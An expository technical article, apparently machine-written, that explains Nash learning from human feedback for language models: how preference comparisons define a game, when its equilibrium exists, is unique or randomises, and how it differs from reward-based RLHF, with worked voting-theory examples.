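# Nash equilibria in learning from human preferences, and whether randomised model outputs are acceptable

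## How does learning from human preferences become a game?

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. Developers first train it on very large amounts of writing, then fine-tune it, which means adjusting it to give answers people want. Much of their evidence about what people want comes from asking someone to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a score for each response and trains the model to score highly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) uses the comparisons to define a contest between two models instead of a score. It trains towards a Nash equilibrium of that contest, which is a model that no rival beats on average.

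The difference matters most when people disagree. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the equilibrium is to give that response. If there is no such response, the equilibrium is to choose at random among several, so two users who type the same question can get different answers. Some researchers consider this a fair way to treat disagreement, while others consider it a defect in a system that should be consistent. The argument depends on the details of the model, the game and its players.

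### From probabilities to an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The rule $\pi$, which gives a probability for every response to every prompt, is the model's policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as a policy whose actions are tokens.

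The operator of the system chooses how to turn the model's probabilities into text. Sampling draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it. A temperature setting $T$ sharpens or flattens these probabilities by raising each to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches it as the temperature falls to zero.

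A system that samples its responses follows a stochastic policy, so it can respond differently to the same prompt. Greedy decoding makes the policy deterministic, apart from numerical noise in the hardware, but may not produce the most probable response. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, and X leads to two equally likely endings while Y leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with X and produces a response with probability 0.3, although the response starting with Y has probability 0.4. Users therefore receive the mixture of answers learned in training unaltered only if the operator samples at a temperature of one.

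### RLHF in two steps

Both approaches start from the preference function. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. A tie counts as half for each response, so $P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1$.

The first step of RLHF assumes that a single number per response, its reward $r(x,y)$, explains all of these probabilities. The usual form of the assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

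$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The formula predicts an even split when two responses have equal rewards, and predicts that about 73% of people will prefer the higher-scoring response when it leads by one point. Developers fit the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice, a second neural network, the reward model, learns to produce the reward for any prompt and response, including responses nobody has compared.

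The second step trains the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart, and the weight $\tau$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. If the policy can take any form, the best one multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. An RLHF policy is therefore stochastic too when $\tau$ is above zero. Its randomness comes from the reference policy, and it concentrates on the top-scoring response as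 $\tau$ shrinks.

### Consistent people, inconsistent group

In this example, one prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the population has three groups. The table gives each group's ranking and its answers to three questions.

| Share of people | Ranking, best first | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| 30% | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
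| 30% | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Total "yes" | | 70% | 70% | 60% |

So $P(A \succ B) = 0.7$, $P(B \succ C) = 0.7$ and $P(C \succ A) = 0.6$. Answering "yes" to all three questions would be circular, and no one does, since each row contains a "no". But the "no" falls in a different column for each group, so a majority answers "yes" every time. The groups together therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described the problem. It leaves them without a Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others by majority. Psychologists have long argued over whether individuals have circular preferences as well, but the cycle in this example doesn't depend on that.

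No assignment of rewards can reproduce this. As Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out for a similar cycle in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the rewards would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B)$, $r(B) > r(C)$ and $r(C) > r(A)$ together. Replacing $\sigma$ with another increasing function that maps equal rewards to an even split would not help, because the rewards would still rank the responses in a single order, and a cycle has no such order. Bradley-Terry is stricter still. It makes the odds of one response over another equal to $e$ raised to the difference in reward, so the odds multiplied around any loop must equal 1. Here the product is $\tfrac{7}{3} \times \tfrac{7}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{2}$, or about 8.2.

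The fitting procedure will return rewards anyway. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit is about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C. These rewards predict that 57% of people prefer A to C, when in fact 60% prefer C to A. The second step of RLHF then trains the policy to increase these mistaken rewards. Starting from a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, a penalty weight of 0.1 yields A about 75% of the time, and a weight of 0.02 yields A more than 99% of the time.

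With unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting the rewards, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance of beating a response drawn at random from the comparison pool. A ranks first in the example because it beats a randomly chosen alternative 55% of the time, compared with 50% for B and 45% for C. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof and traces the underlying identity back to the 1920s.

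That ranking depends on which responses are compared as well as on people's preferences. Suppose the model generating the candidates produces C 60% of the time, and A and B 20% each. Counting a response paired with itself as a tie, the Borda scores become 0.48 for A, 0.58 for B and 0.48 for C, so B wins even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a reward implicitly compares a response with whatever else was in the training data, while a preference function makes the comparison explicit by taking both responses as inputs.

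Many developers also reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the procedure then ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. A, B and C win one each, so they tie, and their order depends on chance features of the data.

The objection to rewards applies where the 40% and the two groups of 30% really want different things. If annotators instead share one standard and differ only through carelessness, averaging their choices into a score is a sensible way to recover that standard. RLHF has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

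### The preference game

NLHF keeps the preference function as it is and extends it from responses to policies. Draw a prompt, let each of two policies respond to it, and ask a randomly chosen person which response is better. The probability that the first policy wins is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

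For instance, a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time wins with probability $\tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac12(0.7) = 0.55$ against "always C" and $\tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.3) = 0.4$ against "always A".

Now let two players each choose a policy, and pay each of them the probability that its response wins. This is the preference game. The payments always add up to one, so whatever one player gains the other loses. Munos and colleagues define the training target as the policy with the best guarantee in this game:

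$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The inner minimum is the win rate of $\pi$ against its strongest rival, which is its worst-case win rate. The outer maximum selects the policy with the highest worst-case win rate. To find the strongest rival, it is enough to check those that always give the same response, because a rival that mixes responses gets the weighted average of what those responses would get separately. "Always A" has a worst-case win rate of 0.4, against C, while "always B" and "always C" each have a worst-case win rate of 0.3. Choosing among the three responses with equal probability is better, because this policy wins 46.7% of the time even against its strongest rival, "always A".

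No policy can guarantee more than one half, since a rival could always copy it and split the wins evenly. In the example a suitably uneven mixture of A, B and C gets there. When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching to another while the opponent stays put, and that is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium policy $\pi^{*}$ therefore satisfies

$$P(\pi^{*} \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

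The guarantee applies to a randomly chosen person and a randomly drawn response, so a particular person may like the responses they get less than half the time. Everyone might also have preferred some compromise that was never among the candidates. The preference function records only which response people choose, so the guarantee doesn't account for how strongly they feel.

In practice developers nearly always add a KL penalty for both players, which gives the regularised game. In the notation of Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, the first player's payment becomes

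$$J(\pi, \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with the divergences averaged over prompts. This changes the guarantee. At the regularised equilibrium $J(\pi^{*}, \pi)$ is at least one half for every rival, and rearranging gives

$$P(\pi^{*} \succ \pi) \ge \tfrac12 + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

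The policy is still preferred at least half the time over any rival that stays at least as close to the reference policy. A rival that moves further away may beat it.

### Who the players are

The game takes place during training, usually between a single model and copies of itself. The finished model does not face this opponent.

Swamy and colleagues use a simple method in which the current model produces several responses to the same prompt, a judge compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of the others it beats. An ordinary reinforcement-learning update follows. The method doesn't need a second model because the game is symmetric, so two copies with the same starting point and update rule would stay identical throughout training. Munos and colleagues use slightly different opponents, either a blend of the current policy with the initial one or a running average of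 past versions, but these also come from the model being trained. After training, the developer keeps one policy, which responds to users' prompts without an opponent.

The judge is usually a preference model trained on human comparisons, or another language model instructed to choose between two answers, and rarely a group of people. Training therefore approaches an equilibrium of the judge's preferences, so the judge's errors affect the result.

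In rock-paper-scissors, players randomise because an opponent who can predict them will beat them. That reason no longer applies once a model is deployed, since someone asking for a summary gains no advantage over the model by guessing what it will write. Cai and colleagues survey several AI safety games in which an attacker searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, and unpredictability might be valuable for its own sake in those games. The preference game has no such attacker. I think this shapes the whole dispute over randomised answers, because any justification for giving them to users has to come from how the model ought to treat people who disagree.

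### From voting theory to language models

Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, traces the idea to a 1965 paper by Germain Kreweras, who proposed getting around Condorcet's cycles by allowing the winner of an election to be a lottery over candidates. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, developed the proposal into a voting procedure. The ballots are used to construct what he called a maximal lottery, one that society likes at least as well as every other lottery, and the winner is then drawn from it.

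Voting theorists usually write the game with majority margins, $P(y \succ y') - P(y' \succ y)$, instead of probabilities. In the example, the margin of A over B is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. An average margin is at least zero exactly when the win rate is at least one half, so maximal lotteries and equilibrium policies are the same for one prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty.

Later authors repeatedly rediscovered the same object. Brandt lists "game theory procedure" and "game theory method" among its names in work on elections. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) brought it into machine learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They had in mind systems such as search engines, which learn which of two rankings a user prefers but not how good either one is. Earlier researchers in that field had mostly assumed that one option beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues thought this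 implausible for large sets of options, so they replaced the single winner with a randomised policy, which they called the von Neumann winner. They also treated whole policies as the things that compete, which is the step NLHF depends on.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extended the von Neumann winner to reinforcement learning in which a person compares two whole sequences of actions. They showed that existing methods for finding Nash equilibria can be adapted to find it. Kaufmann and colleagues credit them with being the first to study this form of learning, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Chen and others that already aimed at the same solution, with an algorithm too slow to be practical in general.

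In a 2023 preprint, Munos and colleagues named NLHF, added the KL penalty to the game and tried the method on a language model that summarises text. Shortly afterwards, Swamy and colleagues proposed nearly the same solution, which they called a minimax winner, and tested it mainly on simulated control tasks. They cite Kreweras's and Fishburn's work on voting directly. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) made the link to voting their main proposal, arguing that maximal lotteries are a particularly suitable rule for aligning language models.

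An election has a short list of candidates and a complete set of ballots, so a computer can work out the lottery exactly. A language model, however, has more possible responses than anyone could list. The available comparisons cover a tiny fraction of them and come from a small sample of people on a selection of prompts. The rest of the preference function is only the judge's estimate.

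## Does an equilibrium always exist, and is there only one?

Any prompt with a finite list of possible responses has at least one equilibrium policy. Usually there is exactly one, but ties can produce infinitely many. With the KL penalty, there is always exactly one equilibrium, which depends on people's preferences, the reference policy and the penalty weight $\tau$. The proofs assume that the developer can choose any policy, but a neural network can't represent every policy.

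### Why mixing guarantees an equilibrium

In the earlier population of 40%, 30% and 30%, no pair of deterministic policies is stable. If one player always gives the same response, the other can find a reply that wins at least 60% of the time, so the first wins at most 40%.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that this disadvantage disappears once both players may mix over a finite list of responses. His minimax theorem gives

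$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') \;=\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The theorem holds because a mixture's win rate is the weighted average of its parts' win rates, and because any weighted average of two policies is itself a policy. It implies that for any target win rate, either some policy reaches the target against every opponent, or the opponent has a single policy that keeps every other policy's win rate below the target.

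Now suppose the target is one half and the opponent has a policy $q$ against which every response wins less than half the time. Responses drawn from $q$ would then also win less than half the time against $q$. But two copies of the same policy split the wins evenly, so no such $q$ exists. Some policy must therefore win at least half the time against every opponent, which makes it an equilibrium policy. No policy can guarantee more, so the value of the game is one half. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) uses majority margins, which make the value zero.

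The argument works only if $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$. An automated judge that favours whichever response appears first in its prompt breaks this rule, but developers can restore it by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

The existence result also needs the list of responses to be finite. If people always preferred the longer of two responses and there were no limit on length, every policy would lose almost every time to a rival that wrote enough, so there would be no equilibrium. A cap on the number of tokens makes the list finite, and the equilibrium in this example is to write up to the cap. With many prompts, the developer can take an equilibrium for each prompt separately, so the guarantee of winning at least half the time against any rival holds on every prompt as well as on average.

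### Solving the example

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the equilibrium policy gives to A, B and C. No response can win more than half the time against an equilibrium policy. The policy's own responses must average exactly half against it, so every response it uses must win exactly half the time. If it uses all three, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.5a + 0.7b + 0.4c = 0.5\\
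\text{B:}\quad & 0.3a + 0.5b + 0.7c = 0.5\\
\text{C:}\quad & 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.5c = 0.5
\end{aligned}
$$

and the probabilities sum to one. The only solution is $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.2$ and $c = 0.4$. Putting these numbers back in gives $0.20 + 0.14 + 0.16$ for A, $0.12 + 0.10 + 0.28$ for B and $0.24 + 0.06 + 0.20$ for C, each of which equals 0.5. Every rival is a mixture of these three responses, so every rival wins exactly half the time too.

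These probabilities don't match the share of people who rank each response first. B and C are each the favourite of 30% of people, yet the policy gives C twice as often as B. In a three-way cycle, each response gets a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. A beats B by 0.4 and B beats C by 0.4, but C beats A by only 0.2, so B gets half the probability of A or C.

Oddly, a response can lose probability in the equilibrium when it becomes more popular. Suppose 70% of people prefer C to A, instead of 60%. All three margins are now 0.4, and the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, so C's probability falls from 40% to 33%. This happens because B beats C, and the policy must give B more often to stop people from preferring C to the policy's output more than half the time.

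### Ties and near-ties

Now suppose that, for three different responses, people split evenly between A and B, and a majority prefers each of them to C. "Always A" is an equilibrium, because B only ties with it and C loses to it. "Always B" and every mixture of A and B are also equilibria, while any policy that sometimes gives C loses to both "always A" and "always B". A developer could therefore choose a deterministic policy here and keep the guarantee that no other policy beats it.

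Brandl points out that a preference game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, because any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. He also proves that a unique equilibrium always gives positive probability to an odd number of responses, so when a coin flip between two answers is an equilibrium, there are others too.

How common is the second case? If the majority margins come from a continuous probability distribution, Brandl shows that the equilibrium is unique with probability one. When there are several equilibria, at least one of them leaves out a response that would win exactly half the time against it. That can happen only if the margins among some even number of responses satisfy an exact equation. For two responses, the equation says that they tie. For four, writing $m_{AB}$ for the margin of A over B, it is

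$$m_{AB}\,m_{CD} - m_{AC}\,m_{BD} + m_{AD}\,m_{BC} = 0.$$

There can be more than one equilibrium even when no two responses tie. Suppose we add a fourth response D to the solved example, and 60% of people prefer D to A, 60% prefer D to B and 35% prefer D to C. D wins exactly half the time against the old equilibrium, so the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium. A policy that never gives A, and gives B, C and D with probabilities 3/9, 2/9 and 4/9, is now an equilibrium too. Changing any of the six margins slightly would leave only one equilibrium.

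Exact ties are a practical concern in a small election. Brandl cites a 1997 theorem by Laffond and others that guarantees a single equilibrium when every margin, counted in votes, is an odd number. Every margin is odd if the number of voters is odd and each voter ranks all the responses without ties.

A preference model for language outputs gives fractional probabilities that rarely tie exactly, but near-ties are common because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues report that adding exact duplicates of a response leaves a maximal lottery essentially unchanged, but that near-duplicates can affect it however close they are. Suppose the example contains two wordings of A that do equally well against B and C. If people are indifferent between the wordings, the policy can divide A's 40% between them in any way. If 51% prefer the first wording, the unique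 equilibrium gives it the whole 40%. If only 49% prefer it, the whole 40% goes to the second wording instead.

Near-ties also limit the claim that the NLHF equilibrium is less sensitive to the makeup of the population than a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward. Munos and colleagues draw this conclusion from an example with three groups of almost equal size whose preferences form a cycle. When the group sizes change slightly, the equilibrium probabilities change slightly, while the reward-maximising policy switches completely from one response to another. The conclusion is right for their example, where the equilibrium stays unique throughout. But where two leading responses nearly tie and both beat the rest, the unregularised equilibrium switches just as abruptly as the reward-maximising policy.

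### Why the KL penalty leaves only one

Munos and colleagues prove that the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium (their Proposition 1). This follows from how the two parts of the payoff respond to averaging.

A policy halfway between two others has a win rate halfway between theirs, but its KL penalty is lower than the average of their penalties because the divergence is a strictly convex function of the policy. Subtracting the penalty therefore makes the first player's payoff $J(\pi,\pi')$ strictly concave in $\pi$. If two different policies score equally well against an opponent, their average scores better than both. The opponent's penalty is added to the same payoff, which makes it strictly convex in $\pi'$, and the opponent chooses $\pi'$ to minimise it. Each player therefore has exactly one best reply to any policy. The minimax theorem extends to concave-convex payoffs like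 this one, so an equilibrium still exists.

To see that there is only one equilibrium, suppose that $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ were two different equilibrium policies. Each would score at least one half against the other, and since their payoffs sum to one, each would score exactly one half. $\pi_2$ also scores one half against itself, so by strict concavity an even mixture of the two would score more than one half against $\pi_2$. This is a contradiction, because no policy can score more than one half against an equilibrium policy.

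The shape of this single equilibrium follows from the best reply. For one prompt and a fixed opponent $\pi'$, the player maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ \pi') \;-\; \tau \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each response equal to a common constant $\lambda$ gives

$$P(y \succ \pi') - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \tau = \lambda,$$

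and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi')/\tau}$. At equilibrium the opponent uses the same policy, so

$$\pi^{*}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^{*})}{\tau}\right).$$

This is the RLHF formula with the reward for a response replaced by its win rate against the policy itself, so $\pi^{*}$ appears on both sides of the equation and an algorithm has to search for it.

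Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, identify this policy as a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to describe people who choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. In its standard form each action's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\tau}$, so a larger $\tau$ means more mistakes. In NLHF the developer chooses $\tau$, and the exponential is multiplied by the response's probability under the reference policy.

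### What uniqueness costs

The table shows the regularised equilibrium of the example for two reference policies. One policy gives each response a third of the time, and the other gives C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each.

| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Even reference: A, B, C | Reference favouring C: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5%, 33.2%, 32.3% | 19.7%, 21.6%, 58.7% |
| 0.1 | 42.7%, 26.7%, 30.6% | 25.2%, 30.8%, 44.0% |
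| 0.01 | 41.3%, 20.1%, 38.6% | 38.9%, 22.2%, 38.9% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 40%, 20%, 40% | 40%, 20%, 40% |

When the penalty weight $\tau$ is 1, training barely changes the reference policy. Win rates lie between zero and one, so training can raise the odds of one response over another by at most a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 2.7 when $\tau = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\tau = 0.1$. Even a factor of 22,000 is small for a language model, because a good answer can be billions of times less likely than a mediocre one under the reference policy. If a response has zero probability under the reference policy, training can't raise it, however much people like the response.

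The choice of reference policy matters at a weight of 0.1 too. With the same human preferences, one reference policy makes A the favourite and the other makes C the favourite. The policy in the right-hand column is also no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time against any other policy, since "always B" beats it 53.8% of the time.

Shrinking $\tau$ reduces the influence of the reference policy but does not always remove it. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the regularised equilibrium approaches an equilibrium of the original game. If there are several, it approaches the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference. In the earlier case where A and B tie and both beat C, any split between A and B is an equilibrium. If the reference policy gives A three times as often as B, the regularised equilibrium approaches 75% A and 25% B, the same ratio the model started with.

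### From all policies to neural networks

These results treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for every prompt and response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table would need $10^{500}$ entries per prompt just to cover responses of exactly 100 tokens. A neural network computes its probabilities from a far smaller set of weights that all prompts share. Changing its answer to one prompt can change its answers to others, so the developer can't solve the game for each prompt separately.

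Limiting the available policies can change which one is best even when preferences are simple. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose Bradley-Terry rewards are 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$. Without restrictions, both RLHF and NLHF would always give the second response. Suppose instead that policies must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing those two and never giving the third then earns the highest average reward. But always giving the third beats that mixture 50.5% of the time, so it is the equilibrium.

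A limited set of policies may also have no equilibrium. The existence proof requires every average of two available policies to be available, and networks don't generally satisfy this. A single network of the same size may be unable to produce the average of two networks' output probabilities, and averaging their weights gives a different policy. Suppose the only available policies in the example each give 98% to one of A, B and C and 1% to each of the others. These three policies beat each other in a cycle, just as the responses do. If the reference policy gives each response equal probability, their KL penalties are equal and cancel, so the regularised game has no equilibrium either. Cai and colleagues define the game over a general class of policies and state uniqueness for those that can produce the same responses as the reference. All three policies here meet that condition, so it doesn't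 guarantee a unique equilibrium unless the class also contains the averages.

Keeping several networks and picking one at random for each response would restore the equilibrium, at least without the KL penalty. A computer stores weights with limited precision, so a given architecture has finitely many possible settings. The minimax theorem therefore applies to the finite list of networks, as it does to a finite list of responses. The von Neumann winner of Dudík and colleagues is such a mixture over whole policies. However, the guarantee then holds only against networks on the list, and the operator may have to store and run many models instead of one.

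Theoretical work often assumes, rather than proves, that the network can represent the equilibrium. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the class of policies is finite and contains both the reference policy and the equilibrium policy. They also assume that an ideal training step from any policy in the class leads to another policy in the class, unless the starting policy is already close to the equilibrium. These assumptions are reasonable for studying how much data an algorithm needs.

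Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, work with the model's weights directly. The payoff is concave in the response probabilities but not in the weights that produce them, so training could settle somewhere other than the equilibrium. They say that nobody can guarantee convergence to the equilibrium without further assumptions. Their main assumption, a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, requires the training gradient to be large whenever the policy is far from the equilibrium, which rules out flat spots where training would stall. They show that this inequality holds for a single prompt when every response has its own adjustable score.

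The result also extends to a broader family of policies with "non-degenerate" Fisher information, which means roughly that any change to the weights noticeably changes the output. Large networks probably do not meet this condition, because they usually allow many changes to the weights that have almost no effect. Even within this family, the result leaves an error that reflects what the network cannot represent, and more training does not remove it.

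*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes the mismatch as unavoidable, since most of these algorithms were designed for tabular policies. When the training of a real network levels off, small changes to its weights have stopped helping, but a network with very different weights might still beat it. Developers can try to train such a network. If it beats the model more than half the time, the model is not an equilibrium of the unregularised game, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is an equilibrium.

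## When does the equilibrium randomise?

Without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy randomises exactly when the prompt has no Condorcet winner. A trained model can also vary its answers on prompts that have one, because the KL penalty leaves some probability on losing responses and operators often sample at a temperature above zero. The KL penalty and sampling temperature also affect RLHF models.

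### With and without a majority winner

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for a finite list of responses with no ties. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every rival, so a policy that loses to even one rival more than half the time is not an equilibrium.

Suppose that W is a Condorcet winner. "Always W" wins half the time against itself and more than half the time against any other response, so it is an equilibrium. Any other policy $\pi$ sometimes gives a response that loses to W, so its win rate against "always W" is

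$$\tfrac12\,\pi(W) + \sum_{y \neq W} \pi(y)\,P(y \succ W) \;<\; \tfrac12.$$

"Always W" is therefore the only equilibrium.

Now suppose there is no Condorcet winner. For any response $y$, some other response $y'$ beats it, because $y$ does not beat every other response and there are no ties. "Always $y$" then loses to "always $y'$", so no deterministic policy is an equilibrium. The minimax theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, so it must be mixed.

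Only the second half of the proof needs the no-tie assumption. When ties are possible, a response that ties with some others and loses to none is not a Condorcet winner, but always giving it is still an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a similar theorem that Duersch and others proved in 2012 for symmetric zero-sum games in general. The version by Liu and colleagues adds that a deterministic equilibrium is unique.

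The equilibrium can be deterministic even when there is a Condorcet cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses beat each other in a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but a fourth response beats all three with majorities of 51% to 53%, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth. A random equilibrium does require a cycle, because it occurs only when no response beats all the others. Each response is then beaten by another, and since the list is finite, repeatedly moving from a response to one that beats it must eventually lead back to a response already visited.

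Liu and colleagues also prove that rewards can reproduce every majority preference unless those preferences form a cycle. Their four-response example contains a cycle, so no reward can represent people's preferences, but the equilibrium is deterministic.

RLHF and NLHF can also give different responses when neither randomises. In another of their examples, two annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and three annotators rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner, with three votes out of five against each of the others. But A has the highest Borda score because everyone prefers it to B. With a negligible KL penalty, RLHF therefore always gives A, while NLHF always gives C.

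Under the theorem, whether the equilibrium randomises depends on which response wins each pairwise vote, not on how close the votes are. If 51% of people prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the equilibrium always gives A, and the other 49% never get the answer they prefer. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, where the majorities are larger, at 60% and 70%, the equilibrium mixes all three responses. Liu and colleagues describe mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but an ordinary two-sided disagreement produces no mixing. How much the equilibrium randomises in practice depends on how often real prompts lack a majority winner.

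### Which responses the policy can use

If no two responses tie, a mixed equilibrium uses at least three responses. Suppose one response in the mixture beat all the others in it. Always giving that response would then beat the equilibrium policy, which would win half the time when it gave the same response and less than half the time otherwise. No policy can beat an equilibrium policy, so no response in the mixture can beat all the others. A mixture of only two responses would break this condition, because one would beat the other.

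The Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses that each beat every response outside it, narrows the choice further. Liu and colleagues show that there is exactly one way to divide the responses into ordered groups so that every response in an earlier group beats every response in a later one, and each group is either a single response or a set of responses that all lie on one cycle. The Smith set is the first group, and it contains only the Condorcet winner if there is one.

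An equilibrium policy never gives a response outside the Smith set. Suppose a policy did so with probability $q$. If $q = 1$, any member of the Smith set beats it. If $q < 1$, construct a rival by removing the policy's outside responses and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With probability $1-q$, the original policy draws from the Smith set in the same proportions as the rival and wins half the time. With probability $q$, it draws an outside response, which wins less than half the time against any response the rival gives. Its overall win rate against the rival is below one half, so it is not an equilibrium policy.

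The equilibrium can exclude a response that many people like best. If 40% of people rank a response first and the other 60% rank it last, a majority prefers every alternative to it, so the equilibrium gives it zero probability.

Belonging to the Smith set does not guarantee a response any probability either. If the set has three members, the equilibrium gives all of them some probability, since it needs at least three. With four members, it may leave one out. In an example from Liu and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote. A fourth response, D, beats A by the same margin but loses to B and C by that margin. All four are in the Smith set because a cycle runs through them, from A to B to C to D and back to A. But the unique equilibrium is an even mixture of A, B and C, against which D wins only 44% of the time. Liu and colleagues regard this as a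 shortcoming and suggest looking for methods that would keep responses like D.

### Changing what a win is worth

In the preference game, each player's payoff is the probability of winning, but a developer could use another payoff. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which the first player receives $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$ for some function $\Psi$ and the second player tries to minimise that amount. NLHF corresponds to $\Psi(t) = t$. With other functions the game may not be symmetric, so the results concern the first player's policy.

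The table gives their necessary and sufficient conditions, assuming no ties. The second and third rows also assume that $\Psi$ is continuous at one half.

| What the policy does | Condition on $\Psi$ |
|---|---|
| Always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one (Condorcet consistency) | $\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t > \tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |
| Does this, and also mixes whenever there is no winner | $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for all $t$, and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |
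| Never gives a response outside the Smith set (Smith consistency) | $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for all $t$, and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |

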